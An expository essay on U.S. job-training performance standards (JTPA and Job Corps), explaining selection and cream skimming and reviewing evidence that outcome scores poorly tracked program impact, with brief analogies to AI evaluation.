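# When performance standards reward selection rather than impact: evidence from job training and lessons for AI evaluation

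## Outcomes, impact and selection

A performance standard is a target level of a measured outcome, with rewards or penalties attached. From 1983 to 2000, the United States ran its main job-training program for poor people under such standards. Local training centers earned extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs at good enough wages when they left the program or about three months later.

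A center can do well on such a test while helping its trainees very little. Many people who enter a training program would have found work within a few months without it, and a center that enrolls a lot of them will report a high employment rate regardless of the quality of its training. People who evaluate AI systems face the same problem when they count the tasks workers finished with a model's help or the crash-free miles a self-driving car covered. These counts do not separate what the system contributed from what would have happened anyway. Job training is useful for studying this problem because economists could compare the centers' grades with the results of a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the program. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002) that the grades were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to how much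 the program had helped.

### With the program and without it

Economists describe the problem with two numbers for each person. Y1 is the person's outcome with the program, and Y0 is the same person's outcome without it. For a participant, Y0 is a counterfactual, which means it did not happen and nobody can observe it. The program's impact on that person, also called its value added, is the difference Δ = Y1 − Y0.

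Suppose the outcome is 1 if a person has a job on a given day and 0 if not. Then Δ is 1 for someone who has a job only because of the training, and 0 for someone who would have had a job either way or been out of work either way. Δ can also be −1, for example when training leads someone to go on to further schooling instead of taking a job. That person counts as out of work at the three-month check but may earn more for decades afterwards. *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) therefore gives each person a Y1 and a Y0 at every age, and treats the value of training as the sum of the yearly differences, discounted to the present, minus the cost.

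Averaging over everyone a center served gives

average Y1 = average Y0 + average Δ.

This equation holds by arithmetic for any center in any year. The left-hand side is the center's score. It rises if the training improves, but just as much if the center starts with people who were already more likely to find work.

The notation assumes that a person's two outcomes do not depend on who else enrolls, as Heckman and colleagues state explicitly. If a trainee takes a vacancy that another jobseeker in the same town would have filled, the trainee's Δ is 1, but employment in the town does not rise.

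Take two imaginary centers.

| | Center A | Center B |
|---|---|---|
| Have a job after the program (average Y1) | 65% | 45% |
| Would have had one anyway (average Y0) | 60% | 30% |
| Impact (average Δ) | 5 points | 15 points |

Center A scores 20 points higher than center B on outcomes but 10 points lower on impact, because A adds 5 jobs for every 100 people trained and B adds 15. A's lead on outcomes comes entirely from its intake, whose members were 30 points more likely to find work without training. A could raise its score from 65% to 75% without changing its training by recruiting applicants of whom 70% would have found jobs anyway. To gain the same 10 points with its present intake, B would have to raise its impact from 15 points to 25.

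An official who sees only the top row of the table will reward A. Under the American system, officials saw roughly the kind of information in that row, with some corrections.

### The Job Training Partnership Act

The U.S. Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in October 1982, and programs under it began a year later. The Workforce Investment Act replaced it in July 2000. The federal government supplied the money and the broad rules, states handled part of the administration, and about 620 local agencies ran the program, each with a monopoly in its own area. These agencies, the training centers, offered classroom training, subsidized on-the-job training at private firms, help with job search and, mainly for young people, basic education and work experience. Many contracted out the teaching to community colleges, nonprofits or companies.

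At least 90% of participants had to be economically disadvantaged, which usually meant they received welfare or food stamps or had a family income near the poverty line. The other 10% could have a different barrier to work, such as poor English or a criminal record. Adult women made up 30% of participants in the Act's main programs for disadvantaged adults and youths, adult men 25%, and young people in and out of school the rest, according to Education Week (1994). The GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the number served at roughly one million a year, on a budget of about $1.6 billion in fiscal 1995.

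The centers served a small share of the people who qualified. Congress put the share at 5% when it amended the Act in *Public Law 102-367* (1992). Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) put it below 3% in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a book with the same title as the earlier paper. On either estimate, the centers could choose from many more eligible people than they served.

In Section 106 of the Act, Congress defined the basic measure of performance for adult training as the increase in employment and earnings, and the reduction in welfare dependency, "resulting from participation in the program". This is the program's impact, Δ in the notation above. But the same section left the Secretary of Labor to set the actual standards from "appropriate factors", and the first example listed was placement in a job.

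The Department of Labor began with four measures for adults:

- the share of people leaving the program who had a job on the day they left;
- the same share among welfare recipients;
- the average wage of those with jobs;
- the center's spending per person placed.

In program year 1988 it added four more measures, taken 13 weeks after exit: the employment rate, the employment rate of welfare recipients, average weekly earnings and average weeks worked. It then dropped the exit measures for adults. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) dates this change to program year 1990, while *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) places it after 1992. All eight measured Y1 or cost.

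The department justified this by saying that its officials believed virtually all participants were unemployed on arrival, so a job at exit would be a gain. Barnow and Smith call the belief incorrect. People who already had jobs could enroll, and Courty and Marschke point out that someone who entered with a job and left with the same job counted as a success. A true before-and-after comparison would not have measured impact either, because people tend to enter training programs just after their earnings have fallen, a pattern known as Ashenfelter's dip. Some of them would have recovered without the program, and the comparison would include their recovery in the program's measured effect.

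The measures determined awards in three steps. The department first set a national starting point for each measure. For most measures, it chose the 25th percentile of centers' results over the previous two years, so that about three-quarters of centers could expect to pass. Most states then used a statistical model from the department to adjust the figure for each center's local economy and mix of trainees. Finally, each state used its own formula to convert results into awards, paid from a fund of 6% of its JTPA allotment.

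Award formulas varied by state. In the late 1980s Indiana required a center to meet every standard to receive any award, while Iowa paid separately for each standard met. Georgia paid the full award for meeting the standards and nothing extra for exceeding them. Illinois increased the award until a center exceeded its standards by 40%. New Jersey ranked its centers against one another. In 1987 the average award was worth 7% of a center's budget and the largest 57%. A center could spend up to 30% of its award on staff pay, but Courty and Marschke found few that did. They think managers wanted the awards for the larger budget to spend on clients, the professional credit and the political cover. If a center missed its standards two years in a row, the governor had to reorganize it.

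In 1987, the standard for adults started at 62.4% employed at exit, before any local adjustment. Center A, at 65%, exceeds that, while Center B, at 45%, falls more than 17 points short. The adjustment would help B if its area were poor, but perhaps not enough. In Courty and Marschke's hypothetical example, a center with high unemployment and many welfare recipients has its standard lowered by just under 6 points, to 56.6%. With that adjustment and Georgia's formula, A could receive its full award for this measure and B would receive nothing, although B adds three times as many jobs per trainee.

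The measures were averages over the people who left the program in a given year, so a center also earned no credit for serving more people. Courty and Marschke observe that a manager who cared only about the score would have done best to enroll only the most promising applicant and leave the rest of the budget unspent.

### Why officials settled for outcomes

The people who designed the system were mostly economists, and by Barnow and Smith's account they wanted to maximize participants' gains. But nobody can observe an individual's gain, because Y1 is observed only for people who participate and Y0 only for people who do not. Even a randomized trial does not reveal Δ for any one person. It estimates the average impact by comparing the average Y1 of people randomly assigned to the program with the average Y0 of people randomly kept out.

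Trials of that kind are slow and expensive. The department commissioned one of JTPA in 1986, covering more than 15,000 applicants in 16 areas, and Education Week was reporting on the results in 1994. By then the department had replaced the exit measures in force when the study began. A manager deciding whom to enroll next month can make little use of results that take eight years. Routine records, by contrast, provide outcomes within weeks, and a mayor or a newspaper reader can understand an employment rate without training in statistics.

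Heckman and colleagues add that impact measures are controversial because people dispute the statistical methods used in non-experimental studies and object to random assignment in experiments. Courty and Marschke describe reliable impact measures for JTPA as "prohibitively costly".

Barnow and Smith consider two alternatives to rewarding short-term outcomes. The federal government could have paid each center a fixed sum, which would have left local agencies free to follow their own aims, or reimbursed their costs, which has encouraged overuse in health care. Rewarding short-term outcomes used outcomes (Y1) in place of impact (Δ) and measured them over a few weeks instead of a working life, though it looks reasonable compared with either alternative. The scheme could serve its purpose only if the people and services that raised early outcomes also produced lasting gains.

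### Cream skimming

Critics of the standards worried most about cream skimming, which means choosing people because they are likely to score well, whether or not the program will help them. Writers had been vague about whether this meant picking people with a high Y0 or a high Y1. Heckman and colleagues settle on Y1, since that is what the center gets paid for. The center receives the same award whether a high Y1 comes from a high Y0 or from a large impact.

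In practice, the two definitions probably select mostly the same people. In JTPA, participants differed in Y1 mostly because they differed in Y0, and impact varied much less. Caseworkers also seem to predict participants' outcomes fairly well but their gains from training poorly.

Whether cream skimming does harm depends on how Y0 and Δ are related, and Heckman and colleagues consider each possibility. If training adds the same amount for everybody, a center that skims produces as many extra jobs as one that does not. Skimming is then only unfair, because the places go to the people who need them least. That still matters under JTPA, since Congress meant the training for those who could benefit and who were "most in need". If impact is unrelated to Y0, skimming also reduces the number of extra jobs, because the center passes over some people who would gain a lot in favor of people with good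 prospects. The loss of jobs is larger still if the people with the worst prospects gain the most, as the comparison of centers A and B might suggest. If the people with the best prospects gain the most, a center that skims happens to choose roughly the right people. So a program accused of cream skimming is not necessarily wasting money.

By 1988, nine of the sixteen states that Courty and Marschke studied were paying centers to enroll groups such as high-school dropouts and older workers. Federal rules later required that at least 65% of participants in the adult program be "hard to serve" (Forman and Lordeman, 1998, *The Job Training Partnership Act*).

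### Three forms of selection

Cream skimming is one kind of selection. Selection occurs when the process that decides which cases, entrants or results count toward a score is related to how well they would have done anyway. It takes three forms, which differ in who chooses.

Selection of cases is the center's own choice of whom to serve. When the center does this deliberately, it is cream skimming. The AI counterpart is an evaluator who tests a model mostly on easy tasks.

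Self-selection happens before any caseworker is involved. JTPA's eligibility rules covered many people with little reason to apply, such as the working poor with steady jobs, and others who never heard of the program. Barnow and Smith report that lack of awareness did much to keep out people with fewer than ten years of schooling, and the staff had little control over that. A critic who compares a center's trainees with the whole eligible population will therefore blame the center for some choices it did not make. But the selection raises average Y0 regardless of who is responsible for it.

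Self-selection can similarly inflate the estimated benefit of an AI tool, because keen users sign up early and may get more out of it than their colleagues would. It can also push an estimate down. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of whether AI tools speed up software developers, and found that some developers and tasks were dropping out. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher for those developers and tasks than for the ones that stayed.

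Selection of results comes last, after the outcomes are known. Only people whom a JTPA center had formally enrolled counted toward its score, and for about a decade centers had wide freedom over when to enroll someone. Some gave job-search help first and enrolled only those who found a job. If a center helps 100 people this way and enrolls only the 40 who find work, it reports a placement rate of 100%, although the average Y1 of the people it served is 40%.

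Selecting results is harder to correct for than the other two forms of selection. When a center picks its trainees or the trainees pick themselves, the score is still the true average Y1 of the people served, and an analyst who could estimate their average Y0 could subtract it to recover the impact. The score is no longer that average if the center picks its results, and the analyst would need data on the missing 60 people, which the file doesn't contain. Outside readers have the same problem when an AI developer runs a test many times and publishes only the best score.

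## Whether participants' outcomes tracked program impact

Researchers have used two randomized trials to check whether the participants with the best early outcomes also gained the most from training. They used the National JTPA Study, commissioned in 1986, mainly to compare kinds of participants, and the National Job Corps Study, a trial of a separate federal program for young people, to compare training centers.

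### The National JTPA Study

The organizers of the JTPA study tried to choose centers at random, but too many refused. They settled for 16 volunteers and, to save money, left out centers with small enrollments. On average, the 16 looked much like the other centers. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, treat their results from these 16 as suggestive for JTPA as a whole.

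At each center, applicants whom the staff had accepted were randomly assigned to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group could enroll, and the center had to turn away the control group for the next 18 months. Interviewers asked both groups about jobs and earnings after about 18 months, and interviewed a random subsample again at about 30 months.

A trial gives only average impacts, so Heckman and colleagues needed groups to compare. They formed 43 overlapping subgroups of adults from eight characteristics recorded before random assignment: race, age, education, marital status, time since the last job, training center, receipt of food stamps, and receipt of AFDC, then the main cash welfare program for families with children. A person with complete records belonged to eight subgroups.

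Heckman and colleagues calculated an impact and a set of short-run scores for each subgroup, separately for men and women. The impact was the difference in average earnings between treatment and control members, divided by the share of treatment members who enrolled. They divided by this share because 41% of the men and 37% of the women in the treatment group never enrolled, and the whole difference had to come from those who did. To imitate the official measures, they scored hourly wage and employment at exit, and weekly earnings and employment 13 weeks later. They then fitted a straight line through the 43 points for each pairing of a score with an impact.

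If the standards favored the people who gained most, participants with better measured outcomes should show larger program impacts. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit went with a $578 smaller impact on 18-month earnings. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was $304, so the true change per dollar could plausibly lie anywhere from about −$1,190 to slightly above zero.

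The table shows the slopes for earnings impacts over 18 months, with standard errors in parentheses. R² is the share of the variation in impacts across subgroups that the score accounts for.

| Short-run score | Women: change in impact | R² | Men: change in impact | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per $1 | −$578 (304) | 0.08 | +$465 (395) | 0.03 |
| Employment at exit, per 10 points | −$12 (94) | 0.00 | +$254 (138) | 0.08 |
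| Weekly earnings at 13 weeks, per $10 | −$37 (88) | 0.00 | +$67 (74) | 0.02 |
| Employment at 13 weeks, per 10 points | +$151 (148) | 0.02 | +$258 (249) | 0.03 |

Heckman and colleagues fitted 32 such lines, adding impacts on employment and impacts over 30 months. For women, 15 of the 16 slopes were negative. For men, 11 of the 16 were positive, and the strongest support for the standards came from the employment scores. A subgroup of men with employment 10 points higher at 13 weeks had a 30-month earnings impact $1,872 larger, with a standard error of $984. Two other positive slopes for men's employment scores were also significant at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a slope so far from zero less than one time in ten. But higher employment at exit among men was associated with a smaller impact on their employment over 30 months, also significant at that level. Seven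 of the 32 slopes met that threshold, compared with about three expected by chance, and four of the seven had the wrong sign.

Some of the contrast between men and women appears in particular subgroups. Women on AFDC tended to have worse outcomes after the program than other women, but they gained more from it. Their estimated gain was $3,624 over 30 months, compared with an estimated loss of $947 for women not on AFDC. Men who already had a job when they applied tended to do well afterwards and had the largest 18-month gain, at $2,839, while men outside the labor force had an estimated loss of $2,194. A center trying to raise its scores would have enrolled more of the men who gained most and fewer of the women who gained most. These are among the few subgroup differences that are statistically significant.

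Measuring outcomes 13 weeks after exit instead of at exit doesn't seem to have improved the prediction of impact. In Heckman and colleagues' table, R² fell with the later measures in 10 of 16 comparisons and rose in 6, although they write that it nearly always fell. They also considered whether the fit was poor because trainees gave up work while in class, which would lower their early earnings. If so, the measures should have predicted 30-month impacts better than 18-month impacts, but they often predicted them worse.

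### Matching people by rank

Heckman and colleagues also used a method that needs no subgroups but relies on a strong assumption, called rank preservation. They ranked the treatment and control groups separately by earnings over the 18 months, and assumed that each treated person would have been at the same percentile without the program. Under this assumption, the median treated earner would have earned as much as the median control earner without the program. The impact on any treated person is their earnings minus those of the control group member at the same percentile.

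Evaluators often assume that training adds the same amount for everyone. This is a special case of rank preservation, which lets the impact vary with a person's rank but requires everyone to keep the same rank with or without the program. Rank preservation therefore cannot describe a program that moves someone from the bottom to the top, or one that sends a would-be high earner back to school for a year.

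On this assumption, the impact for women was zero up to the 20th percentile, because people at those percentiles had no earnings in either group. It was then roughly constant at about $800 up to the 90th percentile, and larger in the top tenth. For men, it was fairly flat from the 10th to the 50th percentile, then dipped and rose again, with wide margins of error. Over most of the range, a person's earnings were therefore a poor indicator of how much the program had added to them.

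The subgroup method gave mostly negative slopes for women, while this one gives a slight positive relationship, so we can be more confident that the relationship is weak than that it is negative. This method assumes rank preservation, which the trial cannot test, and it uses earnings over the full 18 months in place of the scores that centers were paid for.

### The Job Corps ratings

Job Corps offers schooling and vocational training to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at its centers. In the mid-1990s the Labor Department rated each center every year on up to nine measures, including gains in reading and math, certificates earned, job placements, wages and, in some years, an official's judgment of the center's quality. The rating was a weighted average of how far the center had met its target on each measure. The award and renewal of private operators' contracts depended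 partly on this rating.

In *National Job Corps Study*, Burghardt and Schochet (2001) compared these ratings with the results of a randomized trial that included almost every eligible applicant in the country. Between November 1994 and December 1995, nearly 81,000 young people applied for the first time and qualified. The researchers randomly assigned about 6,000 of them to a control group that could not enroll in Job Corps for three years, and followed about 9,400 of those who could.

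To measure each center's impact, the researchers had to compare its participants with controls who would have attended that center. They asked admissions counselors to record, before random assignment, which center each applicant would probably attend. Among applicants who did enroll, the counselors were right about 95% of the time. Each center's control group consisted of the controls whom counselors had expected to go there.

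Burghardt and Schochet called a center high-rated if it ranked in the top third in all three years from 1994 to 1996, and low-rated if it ranked in the bottom third in all three. That gave 17 high-rated centers, 18 low-rated ones and 68 in between. About 27% of the program group never enrolled. The researchers corrected for this as in the JTPA study, so the impacts in the table are larger than the simple differences between the program and control groups. The GED is a certificate of high-school equivalency.

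| | High-rated | Medium | Low-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earned a GED or diploma**: program group | 53% | 47% | 46% |
| Control group | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| Impact per participant | 23 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| **Earned a vocational certificate**: program group | 41% | 38% | 30% |
| Control group | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Impact per participant | 29 points | 33 points | 29 points |
| **Weekly earnings in year 4**: program group | $222 | $210 | $205 |
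| Control group | $201 | $194 | $192 |
| Impact per participant | $29 | $23 | $20 |

The program group at high-rated centers earned a GED or diploma 7 percentage points more often than the program group at low-rated centers. But there was also a 7-point gap between the controls who would have gone to high-rated centers and those who would have gone to low-rated ones, though none of them had attended. The controls also differed by 8 points in vocational certificates, compared with 11 for the program group, and by $9 in weekly earnings, compared with $17. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the $9 gap among controls could be due to chance, but their gaps in diplomas and certificates are too large for that.

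Burghardt and Schochet could not tell whether these controls were more able or lived where jobs and courses were easier to find. Among applicants assigned to high-rated centers, 76% had left school before finishing 12th grade, compared with 83% at low-rated centers. This suggests that the controls were more able, though the groups differed only modestly on most traits. Either advantage raises Y0, and therefore the rating, without any contribution from the center.

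The earnings impacts in year 4 do rise with the ratings, from $20 at low-rated centers to $23 at medium-rated and $29 at high-rated ones. But these differences are well within what chance would produce, and in year 3 the medium-rated centers had the largest impact. Over the full four years the low-rated centers had the largest impact, because their students gave up less pay during training. *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* (Schochet and Burghardt, 2008) used nine years of follow-up data and again found no association between ratings and impacts.

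### Ratings adjusted for the students

Most of the Job Corps measures did not account for differences among students. An obvious remedy is to predict each center's rating from the traits of its students and their home areas, then grade the center on the difference between its actual and predicted rating. *Analysis of Associations between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates* (Fortson and Schochet, 2011) tried this for 100 centers, once with data from the trial's detailed entry survey, which covered work history, arrests and drug use, and once with data from the program's ordinary intake form.

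Adjusting the overall rating with the survey data moved 48 of the 100 centers into a different third of the ranking, but the new ranking matched impact no better than the old one. The table gives correlations between centers' ratings and their estimated impacts on earnings in 1998, about four years after entry to the study. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

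| Rating | Unadjusted | Adjusted with survey | Adjusted with intake form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| GEDs earned | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Vocational completion | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average wage | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Job placement | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Only the GED rating had a clear relationship with impact, and it was negative both before and after adjustment. The unadjusted ratings had a few small positive correlations with impacts on schooling, but the adjustment mostly removed them. For example, the overall rating's correlation with the impact on hours of education fell from 0.17 to −0.03 with the survey adjustment. When Fortson and Schochet sorted centers into thirds by survey-adjusted rating and again by earnings impact, 39 of the 100 centers landed in the same third both times, compared with about 33 expected by chance.

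One reason for the failure is that students at different centers probably differed in ways neither form recorded. Another is that early outcomes were a poor guide even to the same person's later outcomes. A survey measure of earnings built to match the placement measure had a correlation of only about 0.12 with earnings in 1997 and 1998, because these young people moved in and out of jobs so often. A rating based on early jobs therefore contained little information about later earnings, let alone about how much the center had contributed to them.

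### How far noise could explain the result

Badly measured impacts can also produce a correlation near zero. The Job Corps trial was large, with about 150 people per center at the start. Fortson and Schochet analyzed only about 100 per center, because they limited the sample to people who completed the four-year interview and had a predicted center with full ratings.

The standard error of one center's impact is

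s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ÷ p,

where s is the standard deviation of individual earnings, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers in the treatment and control groups, and p is the difference between the groups in the share who enrolled, here about 0.72. The standard errors that Fortson and Schochet report imply that s was about $10,500 a year. With 58 treatment members and 42 controls, the standard error comes to about $2,950. With 155 people it would still be about $2,400.

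The average impact on 1998 earnings was only about $1,400. A center whose true impact equaled that average would have about a one-in-three chance of an estimated impact below −$1,550 or above $4,350.

Noise of this kind pulls correlations toward zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the noise is unrelated to the ratings,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variance in estimated impacts that is real).

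The estimated impacts had a standard deviation of $3,448 across the 100 centers. The average squared standard error suggests that noise alone would have produced a standard deviation of about $3,170. Variances add, so the real differences between centers had a standard deviation of about √(3,448² − 3,170²), or $1,350, and accounted for only 15% of the variance in the estimates. A rating that tracked the true impacts perfectly would therefore have had a correlation of about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with the estimated impacts, and a rating that had a correlation of 0.5 with the true impacts would have had one of about 0.2 with the estimates. With 100 centers, a correlation must be about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study would have failed to detect such a rating about half the time.

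The overall rating's observed correlation of −0.09 has a 95% interval of about −0.28 to 0.11. Dividing by 0.39 gives a range for the true correlation of about −0.7 to 0.3. This is evidence against the rating having been a good guide to earnings impact, but it could have been anything from mildly useful to badly misleading. The range also depends on the 15%, which is uncertain because the estimated impacts were spread only slightly more widely than noise alone would have spread them. The centers may have hardly differed in their true impact on earnings. If so, no rating could have tracked the differences, and there would have been little reason to rank centers on earnings.

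Fortson and Schochet tried to reduce the problem by keeping only the 40 centers with at least 100 people in the follow-up. The negative earnings correlations were no longer significant, and the adjusted placement rating correlated at 0.27 with the impact on 1998 earnings. Seven of the 70 correlations for these centers were significant at the 10% level, about as many as would be expected by chance, although all seven were positive. The estimates are still imprecise when centers are pooled into high-, medium- and low-rated groups. The $9 difference in weekly earnings impact between high- and low-rated centers has a standard error of roughly $20.

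The JTPA slopes are less vulnerable to noise. Noise in the impact estimates lowers R² and widens the standard errors, but it does not bias the slopes toward zero. Noise in the short-run scores would, but most of the subgroups were much larger than one Job Corps center's sample, which reduces that noise. The slopes in the JTPA study are therefore stronger evidence against the standards than the low R² values are.

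### Ratings that shared their errors with the impacts

Fortson and Schochet did find some ratings that correlated with impact, which they built themselves from the follow-up survey answers of treatment-group members who had enrolled. Centers whose enrollees earned more in 1998 had larger estimated impacts on 1998 earnings, with a correlation of 0.53. The corresponding correlations were 0.66 for GEDs and 0.64 for vocational certificates. At face value, these results would mean that the official ratings failed only because they used the wrong data, and that a good long-term survey of participants could replace a control group.

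An impact estimate is the treatment group's average minus the control group's, so a rating tracks impact if it follows the treatment average more closely than the control average. The survey-based earnings rating had a correlation of 0.93 with the treatment group's earnings and 0.27 with the control group's. The official overall rating had correlations of 0.11 with the treatment group's earnings and 0.19 with the control group's.

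But the 0.93 is nearly automatic, because the enrollees made up about three-quarters of the treatment group. If a center's 40 or so surveyed enrollees happened to include several with unusually good jobs, its rating and its estimated impact both went up. Suppose that all centers had the same kind of students and the same true impact. The rating would then reflect nothing but luck, and its expected correlation with the estimated impact would be

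√(share of the treatment group who enrolled × share of the sample in the control group) = √(0.73 × 0.42) ≈ 0.55.

Centers did differ somewhat in their students, which lowers the correlation that shared luck alone would produce. If the 0.27 correlation with the controls' earnings measures those differences, shared luck would still produce a correlation of about 0.47, compared with the observed 0.53.

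Fortson and Schochet tested for this by building the ratings from half of the sample and estimating the impacts from the other half, so the same lucky people could not appear in both. The correlations shrank considerably. But halving the samples adds noise, which would have made even a real relationship look weaker. Still, the survey-based ratings give little reason to think long-term outcomes could replace a control group.

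The JTPA analysis has a similar weakness, because Heckman and colleagues built their short-run scores from the same follow-up surveys that they used to measure earnings. In that analysis, errors shared by the scores and the earnings would have pushed the slopes upward, so they cannot explain why the women's slopes were negative.

### Earlier studies and the home health aides

Heckman and colleagues summarize six other studies that compared short-run scores with impacts, including Burghardt and Schochet's. The earliest, Gay and Borus (1980), matched people who had entered four federal programs between 1968 and 1970 with similar people who had not. None of its measures had a consistently positive and significant relationship with the impact on earnings in 1973. Changes in weeks worked and wages from before the program to after it predicted that impact much better than employment in the quarter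 after the program.

Cragg (1997) used a national survey to study JTPA participants from the 1980s. People with more work experience tend to have better employment after the program, but they had smaller before-and-after gains in earnings. Cragg had no control group, so Ashenfelter's dip may account for some of those gains.

Barnow (2000), in *Exploring the relationship between performance management and program impact*, compared measured performance with impact at the 16 JTPA sites and found only a weak correspondence. He advised the Labor Department against attaching significant rewards or sanctions to the performance ratings. His study and the one by Heckman and colleagues use the same trial, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate trials would be.

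Friedlander (1988) found more mixed results in randomized trials of compulsory welfare-to-work programs in five places, including San Diego and Baltimore. In most of the programs, subgroups with higher employment soon after random assignment also had larger earnings gains. But employment did not indicate how much the programs saved in welfare payments, and measuring employment a few months later made little difference.

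The clearest exception to the general pattern is a demonstration program that trained welfare recipients in seven states as homemakers and home health aides. Zornitsky and colleagues (1988) found that every short-run measure they tested was related to earnings impact in the right direction, with or without adjustment for the trainees' traits. The relationships were statistically significant, or nearly so, for the employment and earnings measures. Measures taken three months after the program tracked earnings impact more closely than those taken at its end, and waiting until six months added little.

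Heckman and colleagues give two reasons why this program differed from JTPA. It gave similar training to similar people. It also prepared them for a single occupation that was short of workers, so probably few of them went on to further study, which lowers early earnings in broader programs. Short-run outcomes may be a reasonable guide when a program gives similar people similar training and its effect appears quickly.

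### What data on participants can hide

All of these comparisons use data on people who got into a program, mostly while performance standards were already in force. Heckman and colleagues give two numerical examples of how such data can mislead.

In one example, a center serves groups A and B and can offer either classroom training or job-search help. Classroom training has an impact of 100 and a short-run score of 20 for group A, and an impact of 30 and a score of 10 for group B. Job-search help has an impact of 40 and a score of 40 for both groups. The center would maximize impact by sending A to classroom training and B to job-search help, but it maximizes its score by sending everyone to job-search help, which reduces the impact on each member of group A by 60. An analyst who then studies the center finds an impact of 40 and a score of 40 for both groups. These data show no conflict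 between score and impact because the standards have already led the center to keep group A out of classroom training, where a high impact would have come with a low score.

The other example is about admission to the center, which has room for half of the applicants. Applicants differ in whether they get on with the instructor, which affects how much they learn, and in whether they take the first job they find afterwards or hold out for a better one. These differences produce four equally common types of applicant.

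| Type of applicant | Impact | Short-run score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets on with the instructor, takes the first job | 100 | 50 |
| Gets on with the instructor, keeps searching | 120 | 20 |
| Does not get on, takes the first job | 50 | 50 |
| Does not get on, keeps searching | 80 | 10 |

To maximize impact, the center would admit everyone who gets on with the instructor, and the average impact would be 110. It instead admits everyone who takes the first job, which maximizes its score but lowers the average impact to 75. Score and impact have a correlation of −0.37 among all applicants, but everyone admitted scores 50, so their scores cannot vary with impact. Selection could easily have hidden a relationship between score and impact in the real trial too, because at Corpus Christi, one of the 16 JTPA sites, only about a third of applicants reached random assignment.

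The comparisons also cannot show whether the standards made staff work harder or better. If extra effort raised the program's impact on every participant by $100, the line relating scores to impacts would move up by $100, but its slope, which is what the researchers examined, would stay the same. A standard could therefore have made every center somewhat more helpful even if it was almost useless for identifying which center helped its participants most. Detecting such an effect would require comparing similar centers with and without standards. The only evidence of that kind Heckman and colleagues knew of for a job program came from Britain, where Burgess and colleagues (2004) found that performance incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

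## How training centers responded to the standards

Centers had some control over whom they enrolled, which services they offered and when they recorded people as having left. Each of these choices affected their scores. Researchers have studied enrollment most, because of the worry about cream skimming.

### Choosing whom to enroll

The simplest test for cream skimming compares a program's trainees with everyone who qualified. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1992) made this comparison for Tennessee in *Reality or Illusion*, using records of 9,109 adults who entered JTPA in 1987 and a survey sample of 1,335 eligible adults. High-school dropouts made up 36% of the trainees but well over half of the eligible population. Residents of the state's four big urban areas made up 24% of the trainees but 62% of the eligible population. Trainees from either group were also less likely than other trainees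 to find work afterwards.

Anderson and colleagues then modeled program entry and job placement together and estimated that choosing trainees at random from the eligible population would have lowered the placement rate from 69.4% to 56.7%. In a later version of their analysis, which Barnow and Smith summarize, the estimated drop was 9 points instead of 13. More than a third of the 13 points came from the shortage of urban trainees, which reflected how the state's training places were spread across areas more than whom each center picked. About another third came from the shortage of dropouts. The centers also did not simply maximize placements. Women entered in proportion to their numbers although they were harder to place than men, and welfare mothers were slightly overrepresented although they were among the hardest to place.

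This comparison mixes self-selection with the centers' own choices. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, instead studied entry into the program in stages. A person had to qualify, hear of the program, apply, be accepted and formally enroll. They used a national survey to study who qualified, and interviews and records from four centers in the JTPA trial to study the later stages. They could not separate applying from being accepted in their data.

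Many eligible people dropped out of this process very early. Among those who had not entered the program, only 35% of men and 42% of women had heard of it under its local name. Just 13% of men and 19% of women had both heard of it and knew that they qualified.

The table shows how much each stage contributed to differences in participation between groups of adults, measured in participants per 10,000 people. The comparisons hold other recorded traits constant.

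| Comparison | Qualifying | Hearing of the program | Applying and being accepted | Enrolling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with under 10 years of school, compared with 12 | +12.5 | −9.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Men with under 10 years of school, compared with 12 | +8.5 | −6.4 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| Black women, compared with white women | +17.7 | +4.9 | −1.0 | −3.3 | +18.2 |
| Black men, compared with white men | +18.0 | +6.6 | −5.2 | −3.6 | +15.8 |

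Women with little schooling were more likely to qualify than high-school graduates but less likely to get through each later stage. About three-quarters of that shortfall arose before staff could decide anything, because the women had not heard of the program. For men with little schooling, the figure was about two-fifths. Staff could have caused at most the rest, which also includes people who chose not to apply or gave up.

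Overall participation rates can also hide disparities at particular stages of enrollment. Black adults had a higher overall participation rate than white adults because they were more likely to qualify and to know about the program. But they were less likely to get through the stages that staff could influence, and Heckman and Smith think staff discretion may have contributed.

Staff had the most control over the last stage, enrollment, and the strongest reason to be selective there, because only enrolled people counted toward the score. Women in families on food stamps were about 5 points less likely to enroll than similar women whose families were not, which is consistent with cream skimming. Adults with family incomes above $15,000 were 10 to 14 points more likely to enroll than those with incomes below $3,000. That could also be cream skimming, but JTPA rarely paid trainees a stipend,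 and poorer people may have been unable to train without one.

Heckman and Smith think the differences between the four centers are their best evidence of cream skimming. They argue that centers specializing in on-the-job training enrolled fewer of the people they had accepted, because these centers could wait to enroll someone until an employer agreed to take them. Their own figures fit this argument poorly. Jersey City had the lowest enrollment rates after adjusting for applicants' traits, but it recommended more people for classroom training than for on-the-job training. Corpus Christi, which they describe as offering mainly classroom training, recommended 52% of its participants for on-the-job training. The evidence for cream skimming at this stage is therefore weaker than they suggest.

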